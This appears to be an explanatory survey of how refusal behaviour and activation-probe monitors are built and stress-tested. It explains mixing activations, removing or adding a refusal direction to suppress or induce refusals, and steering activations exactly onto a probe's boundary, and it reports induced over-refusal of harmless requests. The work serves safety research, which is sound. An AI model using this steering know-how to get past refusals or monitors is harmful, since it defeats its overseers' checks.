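# Interpolating activations to create borderline cases for refusals and misbehaviour probes

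## Refusal boundaries, monitors and borderline cases

Companies that deploy large language models train them to refuse some requests, and some also monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Researchers use examples to build both refusals and monitors, which have to separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. Borderline examples are harder to find than clear ones. One proposed remedy is to create them by interpolation, in which a researcher takes the numbers that a model computes internally for a clearly acceptable request and for a clearly unacceptable one, and constructs a point between the two.

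Two requests in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, show where such a line can run. In the first, someone asks which common household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. Anthropic thinks it is probably fine to answer, because most people who ask this are curious or careful and the information is freely available. In the second, someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. Anthropic asks only for more hesitation here, though most readers would expect a refusal. Suppose a novelist wants a character to die in a locked bathroom, and asks which two products to use, how much of each, and how long it would take. Some people would answer, since fiction needs plausible detail. Others would see it as the second request presented as fiction. Anthropic lists creative writing among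 its hard cases for this reason.

The chemistry is the same in all three. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* has a similar pair of requests about shoplifting. It says a shopkeeper who asks what methods to look out for should get an answer, but concedes that tips on deterrence can also help a thief. The refusal boundary depends on what the person asks for and who might plausibly be asking, much more than on the facts involved.

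### Activations, the residual stream and probes

A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network it computes a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector for a token starts as a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

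x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the total in the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Whatever makes a reply more likely to begin with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" must therefore appear in the stream's vectors at some point. Arditi and colleagues made 13 open models refuse harmless requests by adding a single vector to each model's residual stream.

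A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest useful kind is logistic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The sigmoid then maps w·h + b to a score p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 on examples labelled as misuse and near 0 on the rest. The operator picks a threshold τ and acts whenever p exceeds it. With τ at 0.5, the probe's boundary is the flat surface of activations for which w·h + b equals zero. Raising τ to 0.9 shifts that surface, without tilting it, to where w·h + b is about 2.2.

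Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read the 31st of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and estimated that this took six orders of magnitude less compute than using a separate language model as the monitor. A monitor also has to turn many tokens into one verdict, for instance by averaging over them or taking the highest score.

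The threshold determines where a probe's boundary falls, and choosing it means judging how bad false alarms are compared with missed detections. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a false alarm on ordinary harmless traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because they wanted ordinary users almost never to trigger the probe.

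### The model's refusal and the monitor's block

A model samples its replies, so it can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) therefore treat refusal as a probability between 0 and 1. The refusal boundary is then the set of inputs, or of activations, at which that probability is one half. Nobody can list this set, so they approximate it with boundary pairs, prompts that share a topic and differ only in intent, like the two questions about gas. They study political persuasion, where a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might need different boundaries, and they say that where to draw the boundary is a normative choice for whoever deploys the model.

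A block by an outside system is different from a refusal by the model, even if the user only sees that there is no answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separates three layers: a classifier that stops the request before or during the reply, the refusal that the model itself writes, and a filter on the finished output. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Anthropic's Opus 5. The classifier stopped 794 of them, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. Those 790 refusals are direct evidence that the classifier's boundary differs from the model's, since the classifier had let all of those prompts through. The 794 blocked prompts are weaker evidence, because without replies nobody can tell which of them Opus 5 would have answered. Still, the makers of the test sets had labelled 517 of them benign.

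An outside classifier can also move the model's own refusal boundary in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm, and sometimes responding to an alarm by adding instructions to the model's prompt. A probe reads the model's activations, but its boundary comes from the labels its trainers chose, so it may flag an activation at which the model is ready to answer.

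### Three senses of "borderline"

A case may be borderline because people disagree about the right answer. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several annotators graded the same 225 prompts for harm on a four-point scale, and 27.5 per cent of the prompts switched between safe and harmful on a second grading. People still disagree when they can see the model's reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people read the same 1,050 prompts with their replies, and one marked 161 of the exchanges harmful while the other marked 103.

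Some of this disagreement is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements between language models acting as annotators by their cause. Sometimes an annotator misapplies the task and grades the prompt instead of the reply. Sometimes the policy is unclear, as with a reply that declines to give an answer and then shows how to search for it. Sometimes the annotators' values differ, for example over sexual content. Better instructions would prevent the misapplied tasks, so only unclear policy and differing values produce interesting borderline cases.

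A prompt can also be borderline in the sense that the model refuses it on some runs and answers it on others. Jordan looked for such prompts by taking those that a model had refused once, leaving out the plainly harmful ones, and sending each four more times. A prompt counted as "movable" if the four new replies included at least one refusal and at least one non-refusal. Prompts can meet this criterion even if their refusal rate is far from 50 per cent. For example, a request that the model refuses one time in five will get mixed replies about 59 per cent of the time.

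Finally, a case may be borderline because a probe scores it near its threshold. In one of their systems, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds and send cases that score between them to a larger model. At one good setting, this was 8 per cent of cases. McKenzie and colleagues pass on the cases closest to the median score. They don't centre the band on 0.5 because their probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not correspond to even odds. Which cases are borderline in this sense depends on the particular probe, and retraining it may change them.

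A request can be borderline in one sense but not in others, as one of Jordan's test questions shows. The question asks which advertising agency the model thinks is most complacent about its long-standing problems. Opus 5 refused it on three of four tries, so it is borderline for the model. But annotators sorting requests into safe and harmful would rarely disagree about it, and there is no reason for a cyberattack probe to score it near the probe's threshold. The model doesn't seem to have refused because of harm either. Jordan collected 60 refusals for questions of this type, and two independent coding agents both attributed 53 of them to lack of knowledge, meaning that the model declined because it would be guessing.

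Models can also comply almost every time with requests that a researcher considers borderline. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote requests at five levels of harm and tested them on four large models. The models refused 0.3 per cent of the requests labelled "borderline" and 57 per cent of those labelled "likely harmful". These labels are one researcher's judgement, not measured disagreement, but anyone using the "borderline" requests to study wavering would have found almost none.

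### Why such cases are wanted and why they are scarce

If the training data contain only extreme examples, many different lines separate the two groups equally well, so the learned line can fall far from where anyone wanted it. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse manipulative political requests. Refusals of such requests rose from 9 to 85 per cent, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, also rose from 2 to 74 per cent.

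Test sets have the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. On their development data, their best probe had a more than 95% chance of ranking a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the probe does on conversations with intermediate ratings, which the development data left out.

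Setting a threshold also requires borderline cases. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on data that contained no "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked. On test data, the probe they selected raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of short ordinary prompts and 6.7 per cent of short hard negatives. The gap is partly deliberate, because they were willing to accept some false alarms on hard negatives, but an operator who wanted a different balance would have to include such cases when setting the threshold.

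Borderline cases are scarce partly because of how researchers build their datasets. Some remove ambiguous items to keep their labels clean, as McKenzie and colleagues did, or start from clear ones, as Arditi and colleagues did with 128 plainly harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Automatic pipelines also lose hard cases unintentionally. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals as training data, and with one attempt per prompt it produced no usable refusal for 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the pool. They suspect these may be the hardest examples. Writing good cases by hand takes expertise, and Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity specialists for their short hard negatives.

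Wavering also seems to be rare, but the measurements are less reliable than they look. From the pool of 7,664 prompts, Jordan found between 9 and 144 movable ones per model. The count depends heavily on how one treats replies that the two judging models labelled differently, and those are often the borderline replies. For GPT-5.6 sol, the movable share of the prompts sent again ranges from 1.1 to 29.1 per cent, depending on which defensible rule is used. Gondil reports that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. But with about three answers per request, the possible rates are essentially 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent, so this finding is very weak evidence that wavering is rare.

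A set of prompts on one model's refusal boundary may be far from another model's, and a single turn of conversation may move the prompts off the boundary. Opus 5 answered Jordan's opinion questions 29.3 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 65.8 per cent of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change of context lowered the rate from 24.7 to 1.7 per cent.

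### The argument for manufacturing them

Clear cases, however, are plentiful, and each comes with activations. A researcher can mix the activations of two requests, or move one activation part of the way along a steering vector, to produce as many in-between points as needed. A point between the two questions about gas might then stand in for a request like the novelist's, though this depends on five assumptions.

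1. A path between a clear refusal and a clear compliance crosses the boundary. The reasoning is continuity: if the probability of refusal starts near 1, ends near 0 and makes no jumps, it has to pass one half somewhere on the way.
2. Points on the path resemble natural states, that is, activations that the model produces when it reads an actual prompt.
3. The model behaves at those points as it does on real borderline requests. It should waver between refusing and answering, for example, and not lapse into nonsense.
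4. The label given to the point is right. An obvious choice for a halfway point is 0.5, but that could mean that half of all people would want a refusal, or that the model refuses on half its runs, and the two need not agree.
5. Training on such points improves decisions on real cases, which arrive as text from users.

Which parts of this list matter depends on the use. Finding where a model's behaviour flips requires no labels or training, but a probe has to be trained on labelled activations. Because the probe reads the activation directly, the text the model would generate from that activation matters only if the label is based on it.

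## Mixing the activations of two examples

The simplest way to make an in-between point is to average two activations. The idea predates language models and began as a way to make up for having too few examples of one class.

### From oversampling to hidden layers

Suppose a bank has a million records of ordinary transactions and 300 of fraud. A classifier that labels every transaction ordinary is right 99.97 per cent of the time but catches no fraud. SMOTE (Chawla et al., 2002) adds synthetic frauds to the data. It pairs a real fraud with one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds and places a new point at random on the line between them. Borderline-SMOTE, from 2005, does this only for frauds surrounded mostly by ordinary transactions, since those are probably near the boundary between the classes. In the basic versions of both methods, the two ends of the line belong to the same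 class, so the new point's label is hardly in doubt.

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2017, draws the line between any two examples and mixes their labels as well. With λ as the share of the second example:

x = (1 − λ)x_A + λx_B

y = (1 − λ)y_A + λy_B

If A is a cat (label 0) and B is a dog (label 1), then λ = 0.3 gives a blended picture with the soft label 0.3. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, describe the usual practice of drawing λ at random from a Beta distribution. When the distribution's shape parameter is 1, all values of λ are equally likely. When it is well below 1, most mixtures are almost entirely one example, and when it is far above 1, almost all are close to half and half.

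Words cannot be averaged like pixels, so researchers usually mix the vectors that a network computes from text. Kim, Jeong and Cho (2021) object in *LINDA* that sentences differ in length, and that mixing two sentences token by token may not mix their meanings. Someone training a probe can avoid the length problem by taking one activation per prompt, such as the one at the last token, but mixing those activations still may not mix the prompts' meanings.

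### Manifold Mixup

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, applied the method to the hidden layers of image classifiers. Each training step works like this:

1. Pick a layer at random from a list of eligible ones.
2. Run two batches of examples through the network as far as that layer, which gives activations h_A and h_B. In practice the second batch is the first in a different order.
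3. Draw λ, then compute h = (1 − λ)h_A + λh_B and the matching label y = (1 − λ)y_A + λy_B.
4. Run h through the remaining layers to get a prediction.
5. Compare the prediction with y, and update every layer, including those before the mix.

With two classes, the usual loss for a prediction p and label y is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals y. A label of 0.5 therefore penalises confident predictions of either class.

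Verma and colleagues trained a small network on points arranged in a spiral. Its hidden layer had only two numbers, so they could plot it. After ordinary training, the boundary was irregular, and the network made confident predictions almost everywhere in the hidden layer, even far from any real example. Manifold Mixup gave a smoother boundary and a broad band of low confidence between the classes. The loss rewards low confidence there, so the band shows that training worked, but it is not evidence that real examples in that region would be ambiguous.

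Accuracy improved too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network's error fell from 4.83 per cent to 3.82 with mixup on the images and 2.95 with Manifold Mixup. But the results depended on the shape of the Beta distribution. On TinyImageNet, a harder set, mostly lopsided mixtures raised accuracy from 55.5 to 58.7 per cent, while mixtures concentrated near the middle lowered it to 48.1. On CIFAR-10 the more even mixtures did best. Even mixtures are the ones needed for borderline cases, but training on them can evidently reduce accuracy.

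In another experiment relevant to probes, they stopped the mixed examples from updating the layers before the mix. The CIFAR-10 error was 4.33 per cent, so only about a quarter of the improvement remained. Their explanation is that different pairs can give the same point conflicting labels. A point may be at the middle of the line between one pair, which gives it the label 0.5, and near the end of the line between another, which gives it 0.95. A network can remove the conflict by rearranging its activations so that each class varies in fewer directions, but a probe can't because it reads a finished model with fixed activations. The comparison with a language model is rough, since the experiment used images and every layer still received some training.

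The method raised accuracy from 36 to 78 per cent under an attack that alters the image in a single step, but Verma and colleagues found no significant gain against attacks that take many steps. Someone determined to misuse a language model can also try many times.

### What mixing does to a linear probe

The score of a linear probe, before the sigmoid, is s(h) = w·h + b. For a mixture this gives:

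s(h) = (1 − λ)(w·h_A) + λ(w·h_B) + b = (1 − λ)s_A + λs_B

The second step works because b is the same as (1 − λ)b + λb. The score of the mixture is the weighted average of the endpoint scores, so anyone who knows those two scores can work it out without making the mixture. The soft label also comes entirely from the endpoints. The mixture therefore carries no new information about where the boundary lies. (The same is true of mixing two class averages, which amounts to moving part of the way along a steering vector.)

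Mixtures change what training rewards. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, so training lowers the score whenever p is above the label y.

In an invented example, a request for a toxic gas recipe scores +6 and a request for a sonnet scores −6. A mixture that is three quarters recipe request scores 3, which gives p = 0.95. Its label is 0.75, so training lowers the score. The even mixture already scores 0, which matches its label of 0.5, so the boundary stays in place and only the confidence falls. Training on pure examples pushes their scores apart without limit, whereas the three-quarters mixture fits its label exactly when the pure examples score about +2.2 and −2.2, or p = 0.9 and 0.1.

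If the sonnet is replaced with a question about which household chemicals are dangerous together, and the question scores −2, the probe's boundary is a quarter of the way from the question to the recipe. The even mixture scores 2, so p is 0.88 against a label of 0.5, and training again lowers the score. The most direct way to lower it is to reduce b. If b falls by 2, the recipe scores +4 and the question −4, so the boundary is at the midpoint.

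| Endpoint scores | Share of the recipe | Mixture's score | p | Soft label | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 and −6 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | lowers confidence |
| +6 and −6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | none |
| +6 and −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | moves the boundary towards the midpoint |

Using λ as the label assumes that the boundary lies halfway between the endpoints, which nobody has checked. The household question may be closer to the boundary than the recipe is, in which case the original probe was right and training has made it worse.

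An experiment by Verma and colleagues shows how much this assumption can matter. They generated images of digits rotated by known angles and trained a classifier to tell one direction of rotation from the other. The training images were rotated far, by −70 to −50 degrees in one class and 50 to 80 in the other, while the test images were rotated less, by −30 to −10 and 10 to 30. Training on clear requests and testing on borderline ones poses the same problem. Test accuracy was 1.6 per cent without mixing and 0 per cent with mixed pixels, but 94.8 per cent when they mixed the angles and generated new images from the results.

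They then kept the training images and moved the line, so that the test classes ran from −30 to −20 degrees and from −10 to 30. With mixed angles, accuracy fell to 84.0 per cent. A boundary halfway between the training averages would be at 2.5 degrees and would misclassify every test image between −10 and 2.5. If the two classes were equally common, that alone would lower accuracy to 84.4 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because by the same reasoning the first test should have produced no errors. Still, as expected, mixing worked better when the true boundary was near the middle. It also worked only because they knew the angles, and nobody knows what the corresponding quantity is for the harmfulness of a request.

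In *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, Oh and Yun (2023) prove that mixing can help even linear classifiers. They consider two clouds of points that are mirror images of each other. As the clouds become better separated, ordinary training needs exponentially more examples to find the best direction for w, because so many directions separate the training data perfectly. With mixup, the number of examples needed grows only with the square of the separation. The mixed labels stop the weights from growing, since a large score in either direction increases the loss when the label is 0.5.

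This is consistent with the derivation above. Mixing can improve the tilt of the boundary by making better use of the endpoints. But Oh and Yun's classifier has no b term and their clouds are symmetric about zero, so the best boundary always runs through the midpoint. Their result therefore doesn't show whether mixing finds a boundary that lies elsewhere.

Even mixing's help with tilt depends on the amount of data. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove that mixup and ordinary training usually give a linear classifier the same direction when the length of each vector, d, is far greater than the number of examples, n. Their result is for random Gaussian points and requires d > 10n ln n + n − 1. An activation of 4,096 numbers, a common length in small open models, meets this condition for up to 89 examples. Real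 activations are not random Gaussian points, so the figure is only a guide. It suggests that mixing would do little to a probe trained on a few dozen prompts except lower its confidence, and might do more with thousands.

### When a mixture lands on a real example

A handwritten "1" laid over a handwritten "5" can look like an "8", but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid examples. If a mixture coincides with a valid example, no classifier can fit both the mixture's divided label and the example's single label. With its default setting, mixup did not improve on ordinary training on four of their eight image datasets.

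The best justification for soft labels is that mixtures off the manifold have no correct label. A researcher may therefore choose any label that makes the classifier behave sensibly, and one that changes evenly along the line between the two examples is a reasonable choice. Used this way, mixup regularises the classifier, much as a penalty on large weights does. This justification fails if the mixtures are meant to stand in for real borderline requests, because they are then useful only if they resemble real requests, which have labels of their own.

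Chidambaram and colleagues reduce the problem to three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. The outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another. An even mixture of the outer two lands on the middle point but carries their label. A small network trained with mixing gave the middle point a 16 per cent probability of belonging to the wrong class when all mixing weights were equally likely. The probability rose to 65 per cent when nearly all mixtures were even, so the network misclassified one of its training examples.

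They also prove that this cannot happen to the best possible mixup classifier if no real example lies on a line between another example and a member of a different class. Standard image sets seem to meet that condition. Even with nearly all mixtures at the midpoint, training accuracy was within 1 per cent of that from ordinary training, and the mixtures stayed well away from real images of other classes. This challenges Guo and colleagues' explanation for their poor results. Exact collisions are probably rare in so many dimensions. But the proof covers classifiers flexible enough to treat two nearby points differently, and a linear probe has only one flat boundary.

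Classifying the training examples correctly does not guarantee a correct boundary either. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the best mixup classifier assigns a point between the classes to whichever class is nearer along the lines joining examples through that point. This again puts the boundary halfway, so using a more flexible probe would not remove this assumption.

Intrusion is harder to see in text. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, showed it by having a language model turn mixed vectors back into sentences. They trained only an adaptor, a small network that converts each vector into a form the language model can process. The vectors came from BERT, a small text model, and the task was to classify questions by the kind of answer they require. An even mixture of a question about what the Milky Way is and one about the year of Mercury's discovery became "What is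 the name of this planet?" The original questions ask for a description and a number, but the new one belongs to a third class, questions that ask for the name of a thing. Other mixtures belonged wholly to one of the two original classes. Intrusion was most common near the midpoint but also occurred in mixtures that were 90 per cent one sentence.

The decoding may cause some of this. When Kong and colleagues skipped the stage that tuned the adaptor to the task, classifiers trained on its sentences lost up to 21 points of accuracy, so the text depends heavily on how the vector is decoded. Their examples are good evidence that soft labels often fail to fit the decoded text, but weaker evidence about what the vector itself represents.

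With only two classes, harmful and harmless, a mixture cannot land in a third, but it can still land near a request with a clear label. That request might be a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) plots activations in two dimensions, and in the deeper layers the jailbreak prompts appear between the harmless and the openly harmful ones. An even mixture might therefore land near a jailbreak, which should be labelled 1 (harmful), not 0.5. The plots are only weak evidence for this because they use t-SNE, which distorts distances. Mixtures also lie on a straight line between two examples, so if natural activations form a curved region, the mixtures may fall outside it.

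### Nearby pairs, learned mixing and better labels

One reply is to mix only examples that are already close. Jin and colleagues describe Local Mixup, which gives less weight to mixtures of distant examples. For refusals, this would mean mixing the two sides of a boundary pair, such as the two questions about household gas, instead of a gas recipe and a sonnet. If the line separates the two sides, the halfway guess can be wrong by at most half the distance between them, so it is safer for closer pairs. But someone has to write the boundary pairs first, and the reason for mixing was a shortage of cases like these.

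Guo and colleagues instead learn how to mix. In their method, AdaMixUp, one network sets a range of mixing weights for each pair, and a second is trained to distinguish the mixtures from real examples. Training favours weights whose mixtures the second network can distinguish, since those mixtures do not lie on the manifold of real examples. AdaMixUp did better than both ordinary training and standard mixup on all eight image sets. On CIFAR-10 its error was 3.52 per cent, compared with 5.53 for ordinary training and 4.24 for standard mixup. When they mixed in a layer near the output, the error rose to 4.94 per cent, and the second network was poor at distinguishing mixtures from real examples.

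AdaMixUp's objective is also wrong for creating borderline cases. It selects mixtures that don't resemble real examples, whereas a mixture used to represent a borderline request should be hard to distinguish from the activation of an actual prompt. A researcher could reverse the objective and keep the mixtures that resemble real activations, but soft labels are hardest to justify for those mixtures.

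LINDA learns to interpolate the text itself. Kim and colleagues trained a network on a million pairs of Wikipedia sentences. The network encodes each sentence as a sequence of vectors, stretches or shrinks the two sequences to a common length, mixes them and generates a new sentence. The training objective is to reproduce each original with a probability that matches its share in the mixture. Kim and colleagues noticed that a network could achieve this by storing the two sentences separately within the mixture instead of blending them. To discourage this, they hid some of the words, added noise and kept the vectors close to zero.

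An ordinary language model has had no such training, so the average of two of its activations might represent two requests at once, each at half strength, rather than a single request of intermediate harmfulness.

Other work keeps the mixture but changes how it is labelled. Kong and colleagues had a language model assign each decoded sentence to one class, and classifiers trained on these labels did better than those trained on soft labels at every mixing weight they tried. This method drops the assumption that a mixture halfway between two examples should get a label halfway between theirs, but it relies on the labelling model's judgement. People disagree about how to label real borderline requests, and the model's labels are open to the same disagreement.

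*HiMix* (2026), a detector of computer-generated images, labels mixtures of real and generated pictures as "fake", even when they are almost entirely real. The equivalent for a misuse probe would be to label every mixture as misuse, which deliberately moves the boundary towards the harmless side and could cause more false alarms. To check that the detector was not simply reacting to traces of blending, *HiMix* includes a control that labels mixtures of two real images as fake. False alarms on genuine images rose only from 1.13 to 1.41 per cent. This small rise is reassuring about false alarms but is weaker evidence about blending, since a detector that had learned to spot blended images would also classify unblended genuine images as real.

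### Mixing in harm, jailbreak and deception probes

Six searches of the preprint literature up to late 2026 found no harm, jailbreak or deception detector trained on mixed language-model activations. The searches did not cover blogs, news or companies' internal work, so such a detector may exist.

Researchers usually train probes on unmixed activations with yes-or-no labels. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, was 99 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and 83 and 84 per cent on two other safety test sets. The paper lists its yes-or-no labels as a limitation because real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores. Soft labels from mixtures would give a probe finer-grained targets, but the extra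 detail would come from the mixing formula rather than from anyone's judgement of risk.

The closest evidence on whether mixing would help such a probe comes from Kong and colleagues' tests of ordinary mixup on text vectors. With one labelled example per class, mixup raised accuracy on news topics from 70.1 to 76.4 per cent. With the full training sets, it lowered accuracy on all three of their tasks by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Clear examples of harmful and harmless requests are plentiful, so training a misuse probe is more like training with the full sets. But these tests measured accuracy on ordinary examples, and mixup could improve a probe near the boundary without improving it on those.

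## Moving an activation along a steering vector

Steering needs only one example, instead of the two needed for every mixture. A researcher computes a direction once and can then add it to any activation. For refusals, researchers usually use the refusal direction.

### Computing the refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran their harmful and harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's text. At those tokens the model has read the whole request and is about to start its reply. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions (μ1) and over the harmless ones (μ0), then subtracted:

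v = μ1 − μ0

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts, so v mainly reflects how the two groups differ. The length of v is the distance between the two averages.

This gave one candidate vector per layer and token position. Using a separate set of prompts, Arditi and colleagues chose a vector that prevented refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little. They then added this vector to the activations of every token at the layer it came from. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B now refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so their refusal rates can include replies that apologise and then help.

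*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) chooses the vector without looking at replies. It steers harmless prompts towards refusal and harmful prompts towards compliance, and keeps the candidate whose steered activations point in nearly the same direction as the natural activations of the opposite group. This is close to what is needed for making borderline cases, because it favours vectors that produce natural-looking activations. But it compares only group averages, and the average of many steered activations can look natural even if few of the individual ones do.

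### Partial steering and the space between the averages

Starting at the harmless average and moving a fraction λ of the way along v gives:

μ0 + λ(μ1 − μ0) = (1 − λ)μ0 + λμ1

The left side is partial steering and the right side is a mixture of the two class averages, so the two methods give the same result for averages. When λ is between 0 and 1, the result lies between μ0 and μ1.

In practice, researchers steer the activation h of an actual prompt, which gives h + αv. To see where this lands, it helps to measure how far along the line from μ0 to μ1 an activation is:

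t(h) = (h − μ0)·v / (v·v)

The value t is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one, and adding αv raises it by α. A strength of 0.5 therefore moves an activation to halfway between the two averages only if it starts at t = 0. Suppose a harmless question about cleaning products starts at 0.4 because it mentions toxic fumes. Steering it at strength 0.5 takes it to 0.9, almost level with the average harmful request. A request for a gas recipe that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.6, which may be higher than any harmful request in the data.

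Steering also leaves the parts of the activation at right angles to v unchanged, including much of whatever represents the topic. The yoga question's activation moves parallel to the line between the averages, and may never reach the activation of a real harmful request. Mixing two examples, by contrast, follows a line with a real activation at each end.

For a linear probe with score s(h) = w·h + b, steering raises the score by α(w·v), whatever the prompt. Anyone who wants a point exactly on the probe's boundary can therefore solve for the strength:

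α = −s(h) / (w·v)

If the sonnet request scores −6 and w·v is 12, a strength of 0.5 puts it on the boundary. Cases that are borderline for the probe are therefore very easy to produce. They aren't necessarily borderline in the other two senses, because the calculation doesn't use the model's replies or anyone's opinion of the request.

### Affine steering and rotation

Plain addition ignores where an activation starts. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this by first removing the activation's own component along v, then putting back the harmless average's component and adding αv. In terms of t, their formula becomes:

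h′ = h + (α − t(h))v

Every activation ends up at t = α, on a common scale where the harmless average is at 0 and the other class average is at 1. The edit is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and the constant puts the zero at the harmless average. Earlier methods removed the component along v and added nothing back, which treats the all-zero vector as the neutral point even though natural activations are often far from it. In one recurrent model, this turned the output into gibberish, while the affine version kept it readable.

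Marshall and colleagues compare plain addition with affine steering on Llama 3 8B, using two prompts. One asks what to keep in mind when changing careers, and the other asks for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With plain addition, the model answers the first and refuses the second at strength 0, which is no intervention, and refuses both at strength 1. With affine steering, it answers both at strength 0 and refuses both at strength 1.

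Refusal depends on the prompt as well as on t. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts come close together only when t is slightly below 0 or slightly above 1, and Marshall and colleagues recommend −0.5 and 1.5 for nearly full control of this model. Borderline cases would come from settings between 0 and 1, where the reply still depends on the prompt. Marshall and colleagues suspect this is because the vector is imperfect or because a linear edit leaves some information about refusal behind. A more thorough method of linear erasure did not help.

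Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, change the direction of an activation and keep its length. Modern transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before the attention and MLP steps read it, so they argue that direction carries most of the meaning. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction d and a second direction e at right angles to it, both of length 1. If P is the part of h that lies in this plane and |P| is its length, the steered activation is:

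h′ = h − P + |P|(d cos θ + e sin θ)

The part in the plane now points at angle θ from the refusal direction, and the rest of h is unchanged. This keeps the length of h the same, whereas the midpoint of two perpendicular activations of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. However, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that keeping the length can make text much less fluent at high strengths.

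On a circle, an activation can also move from refusal to compliance in either direction. Vu and Nguyen show four replies by Qwen2.5-7B to a request for a hoax website that would cause panic. At 20 degrees the model refuses, and at 200 degrees it writes the hoax. At 100 degrees it says that it won't create a real site but offers a fictional example. At 300 degrees it calls the request unethical and drafts a site that teaches people to spot misinformation. Both intermediate replies are plausible responses to a borderline request, but only the one at 100 degrees gives the user something like a hoax. The intermediate reply can therefore depend on the direction of rotation, though a single prompt doesn't show how regularly this happens.

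Like affine steering, rotation discards the starting position. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy (2026)* objects that rotation sends every activation to the same fixed angle. The paper finds this effective for a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal but too crude for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Borderline cases also need gradations, so the objection may apply to them even though they concern refusal.

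### Refusal rates at different strengths

Different papers measure steering strength on different scales. Arditi and colleagues keep v at its full length, so a strength of 1 covers the distance between the averages. Others rescale v to length 1, so the strength equals the distance moved in activation space. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) do this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where near-total refusal requires a strength of 100 on Gemma-2-9B but only 2.5 on Llama-3-8B. Activations also grow longer from layer to layer, so the same strength is a smaller relative change in a later layer.

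Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions, each from a different kind of request that a model should not simply answer. Some of these requests are harmful, such as those for help with crimes. Others are incomplete, have no determinable answer, or ask for something the model cannot do. They steered Gemma along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using a separate classifier to identify refusals. The table shows results for four directions.

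| Requests used to build the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| No determinable answer | 94 / 22 | 96 / 40 | 98 / 71 | 99 / 90 |
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
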